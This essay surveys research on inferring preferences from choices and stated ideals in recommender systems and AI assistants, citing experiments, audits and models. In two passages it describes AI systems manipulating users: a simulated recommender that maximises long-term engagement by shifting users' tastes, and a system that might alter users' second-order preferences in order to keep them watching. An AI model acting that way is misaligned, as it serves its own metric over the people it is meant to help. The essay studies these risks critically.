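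The price someone will pay can also depend on numbers unrelated to the product. In an experiment described in 2003, the behavioural economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy goods such as wine and a computer keyboard for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers tended to offer more. This is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a number they have just considered. Later attempts to reproduce such effects on prices have had mixed results, and some researchers found only a weak effect.

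The students still generally offered more for the better of two similar products, so their prices were sensible relative to one another. A machine trained on one student's prices might therefore predict her next price very well, even though the overall level of her prices came partly from her social security number.

### Preferences that people discover

Other economists think that people have stable preferences and discover them through experience. Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis. Someone who has never eaten an oyster doesn't know whether she likes oysters, but how she would react to one may already be settled. On this view, the student's answers conflicted because he had little practice with such bets, and with enough practice his choices and prices would be consistent.

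*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) treats taste this way in its model of film-watching. Each film has a particular quality for each viewer, but she is unsure what it is until she watches the film. Watching it also tells her something about similar films. The researchers found some evidence of this in people's beliefs about films on MovieLens, the site that also supplied the data on members' guesses.

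People's tastes in films seem fairly settled. MovieLens members who rated the same film again years later mostly gave it a similar rating, which would be surprising if they made up their opinions from nothing each time. The general statements people wrote about AI systems also held up well over two years.

Both views could be right about different questions. A person can discover how an oyster tastes by eating one. She won't learn from it how much money the pleasure is worth to her, or whether it justifies an hour's drive, and she may have to work out an answer when someone asks. People probably have more settled preferences about familiar experiences than about unfamiliar trade-offs.

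If the woman has a liking for oysters that she hasn't discovered yet, a recommender with data on similar people could predict it before she knows. But if she forms her preference between two hotels while answering, an assistant can at most predict her answer to a particular question. "Which would you like?" and "What's the most you'd pay for each?" may produce opposite rankings, so an assistant that picks the question also has some influence over the answer.

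### When people see the prediction

Recommenders often show users a prediction before asking for their opinion. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had people re-rate films. People were very consistent when they saw no prediction. When they saw a false prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to shift toward it.

Those people were remembering films, and an old memory may be easy to sway. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested people who had just watched something. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom that was new to them. Some saw a made-up prediction that they would rate it either 4.5 or 1.5 out of 5.

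| Prediction shown | Average rating when the prediction was 4.5 | Average rating when the prediction was 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 3.08 | 2.83 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The gap of 0.70 points in the first row is 0.71 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person shown a prediction of 4.5 would rate the episode higher than about 76% of those shown 1.5. The gap in the last row was small enough to be due to chance, so people seem to have treated the prediction partly as evidence and discounted it when the source sounded unreliable.

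A predicted rating shown after the episode moved people's own ratings about as much as one shown before it, though it came too late to affect the experience of watching. The researchers conclude that the prediction probably influences people while they are deciding on a rating. The false prediction may therefore have changed the ratings people gave without changing their experienced utility, meaning how much they enjoyed the episode.

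The effect also appeared with a real recommender. In a second experiment with 197 people, the researchers showed some the system's actual prediction for a television programme and others the same prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points. Those who saw the raised number rated the programme about half a point higher than those who saw the lowered one, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The unaltered prediction had no detectable effect.

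In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had altered by various amounts. For every point the researchers added or subtracted, ratings moved an average of 0.35 points in the same direction. The effect varied a good deal from person to person, and a few people's ratings tended to move the opposite way.

This pull can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a woman would give a joke 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the system displays 4. If that raises her rating to 3.35, the system's error falls from 1 point to 0.65 without any better information about her. The system then learns from the inflated rating.

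Predictions also affect what people watch. Aridor and colleagues followed more than 1,000 MovieLens users for six months. They randomly divided the 750 films that the site ranked highest for each user into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It asked users for their expectations about films from the second group but never recommended them, so users became aware of the films without the site endorsing them. It neither recommended nor asked about films from the third group.

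Users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group, 1.4% of those they were only asked about, and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. So recommending a film had much more effect than just reminding people that it existed. When users were very unsure about a film, recommending it made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. They were also more likely to open the film's page and read about it.

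This fits the idea that recommendations help people discover what they like, since users responded most where they knew least. But it also means that predicting what someone will watch can help cause them to watch it. If a site recommends a film because it predicts that a user will watch it, and she watches it because of the recommendation, the correct prediction is little evidence of what she would have chosen otherwise. Whether she enjoys the film is a better test, as long as she reports this before seeing the site's score for it.

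### When changing the user pays

A recommender could also become more successful by changing what people like. Suppose a woman watches three hours of documentaries a week on a streaming service. If the service shows her a long-running talent show instead, she watches only two hours a week for the first month, but she gradually becomes a fan and then watches five. The service loses four hours of viewing in the first month, makes them up over the next two weeks, and gains two hours a week after that. A recommender that maximised only tonight's viewing would keep showing her documentaries, but one that maximised viewing over a year would do better with the talent show, even if nobody had intended it to change her tastes.

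Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Each simulated user's tastes were a point on a circle, and items closer to that point engaged her more. Users' tastes gradually moved towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there.

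The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole run. They measured how engaging the chosen items were by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. A third recommender maximised all three measures.

| Recommender trained to maximise | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
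|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three measures over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but the content it showed people had slightly negative value to them by their original tastes. The third recommender got about 30% less engagement and did far better on the other two measures, as expected, since the researchers had trained it to do well on them.

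Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that real systems won't necessarily do so. Their simulation therefore shows that the incentive can lead a recommender to change people, but not how often that happens. Original tastes are also an imperfect standard. A man who comes to love opera because a service kept recommending it may be very glad of the change. The researchers accept that nobody wants a system that keeps people's tastes fixed.

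Tastes could drift without any long-term planning. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes a viewer who only moderately enjoys the films Netflix recommends but keeps choosing from them because searching takes time. People often come to like things more through repeated exposure, so her tastes may come to match Netflix's predictions. Asking her then whether the predictions are accurate would not reveal that her tastes had changed. Comparing her answer with what she liked before might, but standard engagement measures don't make that comparison. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) lists unchanging user preferences among the convenient assumptions that fail in practice.

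### Opposite wants, identical choices

To infer users' tastes from their choices, Carroll and colleagues had to assume a rule for how tastes lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which they published in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explains why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They divide a person into two parts: what he wants, and the procedure that turns his wants into actions, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Two very different men can then book the same seats:

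- The first man values the window at 1 and the aisle at 0, and always books the seat he values more. He books the window.
- The second man values the window at 0 and the aisle at 1, and always books the seat he values less. He books the window.

More bookings won't help us choose between the two descriptions, because both always give the same prediction. The proof applies even to an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. For any preferences the observer attributes to that person, some procedure would turn them into exactly that behaviour.

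Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't rule out the second man, however absurd he seems, by choosing the simpler explanation. They argue that simplicity, measured by the length of a computer program, doesn't identify the true explanation. One of the simplest descriptions of anybody is that he wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. Reversing both his wants and his procedure makes the description barely longer. Both descriptions are probably shorter than a realistic one, of a man who mostly gets what he wants but forgets things and accepts whatever seat the website has preselected.

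People reject the second man because of what they know about human beings, which they didn't learn from his bookings. A language model has presumably absorbed much of the same knowledge from human writing, so the proof doesn't rule out an assistant making a good guess about what someone wants. But it does show that the guess depends on assumptions about how people err, and that a long record of correct predictions can't confirm those assumptions, because an assistant could predict every one of a man's bookings and be wrong each time about what he wanted.

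Asking him helps, because most people who say "I'd rather have the aisle" mean it. But his answer is also behaviour, and the assistant has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. In most conversations that is reasonable, and it is usually safer than assuming that he has always booked his seats carefully.

### Choices that a forecast may not settle

The philosopher Villiger argues that in two kinds of choice, even an AI system that drew the right conclusions from whatever data exist could not tell people what it is rational for them to choose.

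One kind of choice involves options that are "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Villiger's example is choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. Neither career is better for the person choosing, but they aren't equally good either, so tossing a coin wouldn't be appropriate. A common way to show the difference is to imagine a small pay rise for physicians. If the careers had been exactly equal, the rise would make medicine the better choice, but many people would be as torn as before.

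Chang thinks that a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. She might decide to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's health. Before she commits, there is no preference for an assistant to predict. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis over football, when the two were on a par, will choose tennis next time just as if he had always preferred it. An assistant that learned from his choices might present tennis as the better option for him, even though he could still commit to football.

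Villiger accepts that talking to a language model can help someone commit, either by prompting her to reflect or by giving a reason that she recognises and makes her own. Just doing what ChatGPT recommends wouldn't count as committing. This distinction is reasonable but may be hard to apply. If a displayed number can change people's ratings of a programme they have just watched, an assistant that offers three good reasons for medicine and one for philosophy could well influence which reason a student adopts as her own.

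Philosophers also disagree about whether options are ever on a par. Villiger lists other explanations of hard choices: the person is missing a relevant fact, "better" is too vague to apply, or the values can't be compared at all. The student can't always tell which explanation applies to her, and if she is missing a fact, an assistant may be able to supply it. She loses little by asking what junior doctors' working weeks are like before deciding that no fact could settle the matter.

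The other kind is the transformative choice, which the philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates with parenthood. People can't fully know what being a parent is like until they become one, and becoming one may change what they value. An AI system could look at how often a woman watches videos of babies and what she writes about children. But to predict her life as a parent, it needs a general rule that links such facts to how parenthood turns out. Villiger argues that the rule comes either from other people's experience of parenthood, in which case the values behind the prediction aren't hers, or from her own past, which doesn't include parenthood.

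Value is also hard to compare between people. Knowing that parenthood was worth 20 to somebody else is like knowing that it is 20 degrees outside without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Converting between two people's scales requires two outcomes, each known to have the same value for both people, and Villiger doubts that such outcomes exist. Asking parents to rate their lives from 1 to 7 avoids some of this difficulty, but people may use the numbers differently.

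The objection that the values belong to other people seems weaker than Villiger suggests. In the speed-dating experiment, another woman's report was a better guide than a man's profile and photograph. A forecast about parenthood could likewise be accurate even if it drew entirely on other parents' experiences. It would probably be less reliable, because parents' lives differ much more than five-minute dates do, but that is a reason to doubt its accuracy, not to reject every forecast that relies on other people.

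Villiger's other argument holds even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose the woman learns that she would rate a life without children at 7 out of 10. She would rate her life with a child at 8 by the values she would have as a parent, but at 5 by the values she has now. Having a child is therefore the better choice by her future values and the worse one by her present values. Further prediction can't settle which values should count, because that isn't a question about what will happen.

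Some transformative choices may not be like this. If the forecast put life with a child at 4 by both sets of values, she would have a good reason not to have a child, provided she could trust the forecast. Villiger doubts she could, partly because the way parenthood changed her would depend on which child she had.

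## Which is the preference when people choose one thing and endorse another?

The should-want gap is the difference between what a person thinks they should choose and what they feel like choosing in the moment. For example, someone might put a war documentary on her list of films to watch, then come home from work and watch an action film instead. Software would recommend more action films if it learned from her viewing, but more documentaries if it learned from her list.

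### Why serious films wait

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) measured this gap in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* using the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, held three films at a time for as long as they liked, and kept an ordered list of the films they wanted next. They therefore chose their rentals days in advance and decided on the night which one to watch.

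The researchers paid 145 Americans to rate films on their long-term value (the "should" score) and short-term value (the "want" score). These ratings covered 500 of Quickflix's films, and the researchers estimated scores for the rest from features such as genre and age. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about fighting in Papua New Guinea, had the highest "should" score relative to its "want" score. *Alien vs. Predator* ranked near the bottom.

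Customers kept the serious films longer. The estimates imply that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half, or 17%, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films rented consecutively by the same customer. Customers returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when the first was more serious, compared with 11.3% when the first was less serious.

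Economists explain this pattern by present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a documentary gives a woman 2 units of pleasure while she watches it and 6 units of benefit later, and an action film gives her 5 units now and 1 later. She counts immediate pleasure double. Tonight the documentary scores 2 × 2 + 6 = 10 and the action film scores 2 × 5 + 1 = 11, so she watches the action film. When she chooses for next Saturday, neither film's pleasure is immediate, so she doubles nothing and picks the documentary by 8 to 6, even though her tastes haven't changed.

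A customer could also have a sensible reason for keeping a documentary on the shelf. She may seldom be in the mood for one and want it there when she is. Milkman and colleagues argue against this because the difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that they were correcting a mistake. They didn't do it by giving up on serious films, since the films they rented stayed about as serious as before. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 121 people who had watched such a pair out of order why they had done so. About 65% said the "want" film was more appealing when the moment came, and 31% said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood. (These are people's explanations of their own choices, so they are only moderately good evidence.)

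The effect is also small. Among customers with enough rentals to check, 55% tended to keep serious films longer and 45% did the opposite, though chance accounts for some of that. The scores also came from people other than the customers. A history teacher might find *Kokoda Frontline* gripping and watch *Alien vs. Predator* only because her son keeps asking. The records are decent evidence that the gap exists on average, but an assistant could learn very little from them about why one customer hasn't watched her documentary.

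### A user with two minds

If people's choices in the moment differ from their considered preferences, a platform that learns only from those choices may serve them badly even when its operators mean well. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest obviously loves chips, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

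Their mathematical model describes a person who watches a stream of items, such as short videos, and has two systems for deciding whether to continue. System 2 is reflective and thinks ahead. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the video in front of it. A session works like this:

- While system 2 is still interested, each video is worth *v* to it on average. Spending the same time on something else would be worth *W*.
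- After each video, system 2 stays interested with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to it.
- After each video, system 1 wants another with probability *p*, which the researchers call the "moreishness" of the content. When system 1 wants another, the person watches it whether or not system 2 has had enough. When it doesn't, system 2 decides.

The session therefore has two phases. In the first, the person watches videos that she wants on reflection. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* more than the alternative. In the second, she has had enough but keeps watching on impulse. This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each costs her *W*, the value of what she could have been doing. Adding the phases together gives:

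- average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
- average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if the average benefit would be negative.

The platform can measure the length of a session but not the benefit. Higher *q* and higher *p* both make sessions longer. But as long as the videos are better than the alternative, higher *q* increases the benefit, while higher *p* reduces it.

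Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0. The user watches ten videos on average, each worth half a unit more than the alternative, for a benefit of 5. The platform then changes its selection, and she watches 14 on average. If the new videos hold her interest longer (*q* is about 0.93), she wants all 14 and her benefit rises to 7. If they are only harder to resist (*p* is 0.8), she still wants ten but watches four more on impulse, and her benefit falls to 5 − 4 = 1. The platform records 14 videos in both cases.

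The third column below shows what happens when only moreishness rises. In the last column, more moreish videos are also better, with *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos per session | Benefit if quality stays the same | Benefit if quality rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she would watch 19 videos per session and be worse off than if she had stayed away, so she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". If quality stays the same, her sessions are longest when *p* is about 0.83, where she watches 15 videos and gets no benefit. If a platform increased *p* in small steps, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero.

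The last column is probably more realistic, because gripping videos are often good ones. Engagement and benefit rise together until *p* reaches 0.5. After that, she loses more from the extra videos she watches on impulse than she gains from the better quality. A longer session can therefore leave her better or worse off, depending on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two cases to a bowl of salad, which a host can safely refill, and a bowl of chips.

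These are averages, and some evenings turn out much worse. With the original numbers, if she has had enough after two videos but watches six more, she ends up 5 units worse off than if she had never opened the app. The model also assumes that people can estimate their average benefit and will stay away when it is negative. Someone who overestimates it could keep coming back to an app that makes her worse off.

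The platform in this model aims to make its users happy and sells no advertising, so the problem comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked content for the user's benefit would fail in the same way if it relied only on her activity. A personal AI assistant that learned only from what she opened would presumably fail in the same way.

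But Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, so their model can't show whether the reflective choice is the real preference. In the model, nobody gets any real enjoyment from a video watched on impulse, which is not obviously true of people.

### Predicting clicks while hoping for preferences

In *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), the same three researchers and the economist Jens Ludwig argue that this mistake is common wherever software learns from human behaviour. In an inversion problem, the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. Sonar similarly infers an object's distance from echoes, which is possible because physicists know how sound travels through water. Inferring preferences from clicks requires a similar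 theory of how preferences lead to clicks.

Their example is a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner never runs out of milk, and he discovers new foods he likes. But he can't resist Doritos. He used to manage this by buying only a few small bags, but the pantry replaces them with large ones because he empties them so quickly. More data on his eating would help the pantry predict how many Doritos he will eat, but not work out how many he wants to eat.

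The problem also affects software that imitates experts. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. If engineers train a program to predict what radiologists say about an X-ray, it will learn their tired judgements along with their expert ones, and learning the tired ones will make its predictions look more accurate.

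One way to infer what people prefer is to compare their quick choices with their slow ones. In an audit of Facebook, Amanda Agan and colleagues found that the Feed, which ranks friends' posts, placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even after allowing for how interested users said they were in the posts. They didn't find this pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions. Users tend to choose friends deliberately but scroll through posts almost automatically, so Kleinberg et al. think the Feed had learned a bias from behaviour that users had hardly thought about.

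Clicks can mislead even when a person has no inner conflict, because a click doesn't show how much they like what they clicked on. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that shows each user two items at a time. Everybody likes the popular items moderately, while a few people love the niche items and the rest dislike them. If those few are rare enough, the service gets the most clicks by never showing niche items. The paper compares this with a service that starts by showing one item of each kind, then drops the niche ones for users who don't seem to like them. When future visits counted nearly as much as present ones, the second approach reduced engagement by 0.12% and increased users' benefit by 53%. The figures depend on the numbers chosen for the model, but they show how a tiny difference in clicks could hide a large difference in benefit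 to users.

### What people say about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the ranking on Twitter (now X) with users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

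People rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side.

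Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "does not cater to users' stated preferences". This is a little strong, since people did prefer its tweets overall. But sorting tweets by time is a very weak baseline, and users considered the algorithm barely better, even though Twitter had detailed records of each user's behaviour and its internal tests had shown that the algorithm got people to spend more time on the site.

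The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the roughly twenty tweets they had rated, keeping the ten they most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. In the Facebook audit, people's stated preferences had shown no bias by race or religion, so people seem to endorse favouring their own side in politics in a way that they don't endorse favouring their own race. (Half of the tweets came from Twitter's algorithm, so there may have been few polite ones from the other side to choose.)

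The Twitter audit compares two lists of tweets, so it doesn't show whether the people who disliked the political tweets would have clicked on them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) comes closer to showing this. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024, used a language model to label the posts with 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and compared these with the values that each person claimed to hold. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed but −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm promoted, so the algorithm tended to move up posts expressing values that mattered less to the reader. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

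The values in posts that people liked or reposted matched their own fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the values in posts they replied to showed almost no correlation with their own (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). According to code that X published in 2023, its algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Someone who replies "this is disgraceful" probably isn't asking for more posts like it, but an algorithm that counts replies as interest will show them more.

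That explanation is plausible but still untested, and the figures on people's own engagement come from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Values are also an indirect guide to what somebody wants to read. A nurse may value caring most and still prefer to read about football on her lunch break. Still, the difference between likes and replies suggests that some of people's actions match what they say, and a platform can decide which actions to count.

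### Recommending what people would ideally read

A more direct test is to build one recommender for each kind of preference and see which people are happier with. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

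In the main experiment, 6,488 new people said which of 42 articles they were inclined to read now and which they would save for later. Each then received one recommendation, either the article that one of the models predicted they would most want or a random article. They could choose to read the recommended article or take a random one, but everybody had to read the recommended one regardless of their choice. For 2,504 people, the two models disagreed about what to recommend. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the actual-preference model a paternity scandal.

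| | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal-preference article were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service and more inclined to believe that the company had their interests at heart.

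Khambatta and colleagues' title says that ideal recommendations make users "better off", but that depends on what counts as being better off. People enjoyed the actual-preference articles more, so choosing them wasn't just a joyless compulsion, unlike watching the extra videos in the two-system model. The actual-preference recommender was better if preferring an article means expecting to enjoy it more, while the ideal-preference recommender was better if it means judging the article more worthwhile.

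Each person in the experiment also read only one article and said within minutes whether they were better off for it. Someone can feel better off after reading about pensions and still never open a pension. The people who judged the recommendations were not the ones who had supplied the ideal ratings. If they had just said that they would ideally read serious articles, they might have felt some pressure to report that a serious article did them good.

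### Telling a feed what one wants

In 2026, platforms began to let people describe the feed they want in their own words. On Meta's Threads, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of a topic. *Threads Turns 'Dear Algo' Meme Into Official Feature* (Small, 2026) reports that users started writing such posts as a joke about the app's poor recommendations, and that the posts now adjust their feeds for three days. Users can also repost someone else's request to try out that person's preferences, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), published in October, announced a similar tool for Facebook, in which a language model interprets what users write and their recommendations change immediately.

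Instagram's tool for personalizing its algorithm accepted only topics, such as "rescue dogs". When a reporter asked it for "posts from people I follow", it found no results, according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?* mentions that the reporter couldn't ask for fewer advertisements either. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the company was working on requests for people, moods and types of content. Researchers at Princeton University have built a more open tool, Bonsai, which asks people to describe their ideal feed in plain English and suggests accounts, hashtags and feeds that they can edit. It runs on Bluesky, which lets outside developers use its data, as Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* explains.

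Meta says its Facebook tool will make recommendations "more relevant" but gives no measurements, and there seems to be no public evidence yet on whether people who use such tools like their feeds better as a result. Meta could test this by acting on a random half of the requests for a month, then asking everyone who made one whether their time on Facebook had been worthwhile. Comparing the tool's users with everyone else wouldn't answer the question, because people who write requests may differ from those who don't.

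The tools also don't remove the conflict between what users say they want and what they click on. Meta says it combines what users write with what it has already inferred from their behaviour. If a man asks for less celebrity gossip and then opens every gossip post he still sees, Meta has to decide how much weight to give each signal, and it doesn't explain how in its announcement. The three-day limit on Threads suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television programme but is less useful to someone who wants to stop reading gossip for good, because he would have to renew his request twice a week and might not want to when it expires.

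### Wishful ideals and compulsive clicks

People who trust choices over words can point out that stating an ideal takes little effort. Adding a documentary to a watchlist takes a second, and the wording of "how much would you ideally want to read this?" encourages people to give a respectable answer. A man who has said for twenty years that he ought to read more poetry, but has never opened a book of it, may be describing the sort of person he would like to be. He may also have picked up the ideal from his parents or colleagues without thinking about whether he shares it.

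A choice made in the moment can also reflect information that an earlier plan lacked. When a nurse adds a documentary about a massacre to her list on Sunday, she may not think about how tired she will be on Thursday evening after a twelve-hour shift. In that case, her choice on Thursday to skip it is better informed, and a recommender that kept suggesting the documentary would be relying on a poor forecast.

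On the other hand, people often click with hardly any thought, and platforms often design their screens to encourage this. When people have time to think, they often choose differently, as Facebook's users seem to have done when adding friends. The strongest evidence for taking ideals seriously comes from behaviour. If the Quickflix customers had only wanted to seem cultured, experience should have taught them to stop renting serious films, but they kept renting them and got better at watching them. People sometimes even pay to restrict their own later choices, which is hard to explain if they don't mean what they say.

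Neither people's choices nor the ideals they endorse are reliable enough to take precedence every time. An ideal deserves more weight if the person has given something up for it, or keeps choosing it when the tempting alternative is out of sight. A click deserves more weight if the person made it slowly, with other good options in view, and doesn't regret it the next day. If a user says she wants to read less gossip, an assistant should take that more seriously when she has already unfollowed two gossip accounts than when she has only ticked a box in a survey.

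The preferences people state aren't always the ones they hold on reflection. Someone may tell his assistant in the morning that he is trying to eat less takeaway food, then tell it at eleven at night to order a pizza. Both are stated preferences, but the second is impulsive.

### Preferences about preferences

One way to decide between the two is to ask people which of their preferences they want to have. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about another preference a meta-preference, though philosophers usually say "second-order preference". Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure. If she is glad she enjoys it, they call it a righteous pleasure. People can also have meta-preferences about their dislikes. A man who hates exercise may wish he liked it,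 or he may be content to hate it.

People whose clicks look identical can feel differently about what they click on. Suppose three women each read an hour of celebrity gossip a day. One is happy about it. Another wishes she had never become interested. The third feels a little guilty but would be annoyed if anyone took her gossip away. A recommender that has only their clicks will treat all three alike, but only the second would clearly want it to show her less. The third woman's guilt doesn't show that she wants less gossip because, as Ashton and Franklin note, people don't necessarily want to lose their guilty pleasures.

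Second-order preferences can also distinguish welcome changes in taste from unwelcome ones, a distinction that a recommender can't make if it merely avoids changing people. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe app gradually got him to like them, it would be changing his tastes in a way he wanted. People may also care about how a change happens. They are usually glad to acquire a taste by learning about something, and less glad to find that somebody has influenced them without asking.

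Ashton and Franklin add that second-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change her wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might. This stability is a good reason for an assistant to pay attention to second-order preferences, but it doesn't show that they are sincere. Someone can say for twenty years that he ought to read more poetry without meaning it.

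Second-order preferences are also self-reported, so they have the same problems as stated ideals. "I wish I liked gossip less" may be just as wishful as "I'd ideally read about pensions". The higher-level preference isn't always wiser, either. A woman whose family taught her to look down on romantic novels may wish she didn't enjoy them, and also wish she weren't such a snob. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of levels, and there is no particular reason to stop at the second.

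A recommender could also change second-order preferences. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system instructed to respect these preferences might try to alter them first, and they don't know how easy that would be. For example, a video service could show a viewer who feels guilty about her screen time a series of clips saying that such guilt is silly. If she stopped wishing that she watched less, the service could keep her watching without violating her second-order preferences.

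Even a sincere second-order preference usually shows whether someone wants more or less of something, but not how much. The owner of the smart pantry still wanted a few small bags of Doritos, but the pantry couldn't work out how many from "I wish I ate fewer" or from the number of empty bags. Similarly, the user in the two-system model wants to watch 10 videos, so an app that showed her none would serve her worse than one that showed her 14.

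Asking people about a particular trade would get closer to their considered preferences than asking about their ideals. An assistant could ask the woman who feels guilty about gossip whether she would like to swap half of it for articles on personal finance, and tell her that people who read such articles tend to enjoy them less but feel they spent their time better. She could try it for two weeks, then decide whether to continue. If she goes back to an hour of gossip a day after trying the alternative, it would be hard to argue that she really prefers the finance articles.

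## When does the user know something the prediction leaves out?

A model that predicts what someone wants usually learns from their past behaviour, so it can miss anything that has changed since. The traveller's nine window bookings don't reflect his sore knee. But people also tend to think their case is an exception when it isn't, so it's hard to say how much weight to give "this time I want the aisle". Psychologists have long argued over a similar question, whether experts predict people's behaviour better than simple formulas do.

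### Formulas, clinicians and a broken leg

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a patient or parolee will do. A clinician considers everything about the case and forms a judgement, while a formula combines a few recorded facts in a fixed way. Meehl found about 20 studies that had checked both against what later happened. In every one, the formula was at least as accurate as the average clinician, as Camerer recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (2019).

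*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and said that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of them. So in roughly half the studies or more, the two were about equally accurate. Even then, the formula has the advantage because it costs much less than a clinician.

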